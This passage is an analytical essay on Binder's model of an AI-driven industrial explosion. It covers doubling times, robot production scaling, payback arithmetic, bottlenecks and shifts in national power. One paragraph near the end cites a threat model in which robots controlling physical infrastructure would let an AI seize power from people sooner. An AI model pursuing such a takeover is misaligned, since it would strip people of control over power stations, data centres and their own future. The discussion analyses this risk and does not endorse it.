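where the small letters are single numbers instead of tables. For example, suppose each dollar of output uses up 45 cents of materials and 5 cents of worn-out equipment, and requires 90 cents' worth of machines and buildings. The remaining 50 cents can pay for expansion, so *g* is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.56, or about 1.2 years. These numbers are invented, but they give the same answer as Binder's central case with factories running their current hours.

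The present economy can't grow like this because new factories need new workers. Binder says people consume about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also make the workers, it would be worth reinvesting far more of the output.

The next table adds his main complications one at a time. The last column assumes that factories have staff around the clock but still stop for maintenance.

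| What the model includes | Doubling time, current hours | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates, so the result doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to the United States.

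Binder's estimate of the cost of replacing workers rests on shakier assumptions. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body works nearly all the time and so replaces about four full-time workers. He also assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The 130 figure comes from an estimate of the brain's computing power, which could plausibly lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 10,000.

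Binder writes in his essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth, but his technical results don't fully support this. When robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times as much computing, the doubling time at current hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but the difference matters a lot for predicting takeoff speed.

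### How long the build-out would take

Yearly doubling assumes an economy that already produces the right mix of goods. A fast-growing economy would spend about 17% of its output on machinery, compared with about 1% in the United States now. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition from today's economy, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy is also the slowest important sector to expand, because power stations require a lot of capital and the sector is already large.

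If consumption stays at its present level and there are no construction delays, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years at current working hours, or after 2.4 years if work runs around the clock. A more realistic version assumes that work runs around the clock, half of output is saved, and new capital takes six months to become useful. The first doubling then also takes 4.3 years, and the second takes 2.3 years. With a savings rate of 30% and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

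This makes Binder's industrial explosion a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output would double over a four-year period well before it doubled in a single year. (The test uses world output, whereas Binder models US energy, so the comparison is approximate.) Binder's model starts with AI and robots that can already do every job. So even if robotics caught up overnight, the physical economy would probably not go straight from ordinary growth to doubling every year. Takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test only if something else sped up growth, such as radically better technology from AI research.

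### Starting from 60,000 robots a year

If the industry starts by making roughly 60,000 humanoids a year, reaching 30 million a year would take a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. If each robot could do the work of four people, one year's production at that rate would add the equivalent of 120 million workers.

| How fast production doubles | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| Every two years, like solar panels and smartphones | 18 years |
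| Every 16 months | 12 years |
| Every year | 9 years |
| Every 10 months | 7.5 years |
| Yearly at first, then faster as costs fall | 5.25 years |

The 10-to-16-month range is Epoch AI's estimate for mature kinds of robot, cited in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Epoch AI also thought that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Reaching that output from 60,000 a year would take six to eight doublings in about four years, or one every six to seven and a half months.

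Binder's model passes 20 million robots after about four years of around-the-clock work. This is possible because makers of machinery, electronics and vehicles redirect part of their output to robots, so production doesn't have to grow out of today's small robot industry. A build-out within a few years therefore depends on converting existing industry, much as countries do in wartime.

There is enough material to build 30 million humanoids a year. At 40 kg each, the weight of the Agile ONE SN, they would weigh about as much as 800,000 cars. At $30,000 each, they would cost $900 billion a year, about 3% of US GDP. But each robot needs dozens of small, precise motors and gears, and car plants make far too few of those. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but equipping a new kind of factory and getting its products to work reliably could take much longer.

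Part 2 also finds that reusing existing buildings and machines would bring the first doubling of energy forward by a few months at most, because much of the stock is housing or already produces things people need. A rapid conversion to making robots is still possible, because robot-making is only 1.4% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy. A few converted industries could supply that share while energy lagged.

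If a robotics jump came soon and led companies to make a million humanoids a year before AI took over research, four of the nine doublings would already be done. At one doubling a year, that would bring the later build-out forward by four years. If the jump came after AI took over research, all nine doublings would remain.

### Would a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Whether companies convert their factories depends on how much money they can make from robots. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. The payback time in weeks is

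price / (hourly wage × relative speed × hours per week − running costs per week)

If the robot works 168 hours a week at human speed and has no running costs, it earns $5,040 a week and pays for itself in 5.95 weeks, so Binder's arithmetic is right.

The price is plausible for robots made in very large numbers. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says larger humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars but could plausibly cost less than $100,000 if mass-produced. The assumed performance is further from what today's robots can do.

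| Robot | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Binder's example | 6 weeks |
| The same, priced at $100,000 | 20 weeks |
| The same as Binder's, at a quarter of human speed | 24 weeks |
| The same as Binder's, replacing a $5-an-hour worker | 36 weeks |
| $100,000, half speed, 80 hours a week, one supervisor for 20 robots | 1.8 years |
| The same, with one supervisor for two robots | Never |

The last two rows assume that supervisors also cost $30 an hour, and they leave out repairs, electricity, computing and setup, which would lengthen the payback. The rows differ only in how often the robots need help, yet one robot is a reasonable investment while supervision uses up everything the other earns. A jump in reliability could therefore affect takeoff more than a large fall in price.

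A short payback time would make investors eager to buy robots, but they would still have to wait for factories, materials and power, so it wouldn't make the economy double every six weeks. Wages for the jobs that robots do would probably fall as robots spread, so later buyers would save less.

### What could slow it down

Some tasks may still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. If one task in four still needed a person, production could grow only fourfold, or two doublings. Workers would also have to be able to do the remaining tasks, and a former accountant may not quickly become good at fitting cables in awkward spaces. So a jump that left out precise work by touch could still allow a burst of growth,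 though a shorter one.

A missing part could also delay everything else. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that the most advanced chips would be hard to double every year at any price, because their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, so it could devote much more to them and start building earlier. He acknowledged he hadn't examined chips in detail and that his industry categories might hide a bottleneck.

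Input-output tables show how much each industry buys from the others, but not how quickly those suppliers can expand. A component that accounts for 0.1% of a robot's cost can still stop production if only one factory makes it. Binder's model captures such delays only through average construction times, so his growth rates are better estimates for a mature robot economy than for its first few years.

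Energy is the clearest physical limit. Building enough machines and infrastructure for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal could sustain growth for much longer but would badly damage the climate. Binder estimates that, with around-the-clock production and before other delays, an economy powered by nuclear plants would double every 1.4 years and one powered by solar panels and batteries every 1.5 years. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees isn't enough, so the real doubling time would be longer. Metals matter less, reducing his growth rate by only about 0.02 a year even with poorer ores, partly because mining is a small part of the economy.

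Governments could also refuse to let this happen quickly. Binder expects competition to weaken their resistance, because a state or country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, by Binder and Moorhouse, also discusses why competition makes it hard for countries to hold back. But power stations and mines need land and permits, and local opposition can delay them even where the national government wants growth.

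Binder treats slow adoption similarly. He argues that a few years of delay in using human-level AI would hardly matter, since nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair point about when the economy will change, but a weak one about takeoff speed, which is measured from when AI reaches human level. If the build-out takes five years, and permits, retraining and cautious managers add another five, the physical takeoff takes twice as long.

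Trade barriers would do the most damage early on. A 100% tariff would raise the price of Binder's robot to $60,000 and its payback time to 12 weeks, but few buyers would mind if the robot worked as well as he assumes. An import ban could matter much more. A country that made 6,000 humanoids a year, a tenth of the starting total, and banned foreign ones would need a little over three extra doublings to reach 30 million a year. A ban on motors or magnets that it couldn't yet make itself would have the same effect. Part 1 of Binder's series assumes an economy that doesn't trade at all, so in his model barriers couldn't stop growth once a country had every industry it needed, though few countries start with all of them.

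Demand might also limit growth, since people may not want twice as many cars every year. Most output in the model goes to more machines, power stations and factories, but investors would have to believe that somebody would eventually want what those factories could make. Binder notes that bringing everyone up to a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output, enough for over three doublings. Governments might also buy weapons, and their demand for those has no obvious limit.

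A report from Coefficient Giving, Binder's employer, considers several broader objections, including that 30% yearly growth is far outside the historical range and that no part of the economy yet shows signs of explosive growth. It partly accepts some of them but still concludes that explosive growth from advanced AI is plausible. These works reach similar conclusions, but not fully independently, because Davidson commented on Binder's series and the authors share many assumptions. The most important assumption is that machines will be able to do essentially all physical work, which robots can't yet do.

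### Who would gain power

A country that began an industrial explosion early could quickly outproduce its rivals. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rivals' production. It could use that capacity to make weapons without needing many workers or soldiers, so a small population would no longer prevent a country from becoming a major military power.

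Differences in saving could have a similar effect. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries begin with equal economies that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. This gives governments a reason to hold down consumption even when their citizens could be getting much richer.

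Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian governments might do well in such a race. It also considers whether a country could be slower to develop human-level AI but win the race to build factories, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. For example, if a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else took two years to double theirs, it would overtake the rest combined in a little over three years.

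They also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at the ordinary rate of about 2.3% a year does take 30 years to double, but much of that growth comes from inventing better things. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories would have twice as many drones, but not necessarily better ones. The comparison works only if AI is also advancing technology quickly, which Davidson and MacAskill expect.

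Robots could also help an AI system seize power from people. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would make a takeover possible sooner. Uncontrollable software is already dangerous, but it depends on people to run the power stations and repair the data centres until there are enough capable robots to do that work.

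Within countries, Binder worries about what happens when governments no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position. He doesn't consider this inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. By his figures, governments would still need human workers during the first several years of the build-out, and that may be the best time for citizens to secure a share of the machines' output and a say in how governments use them.
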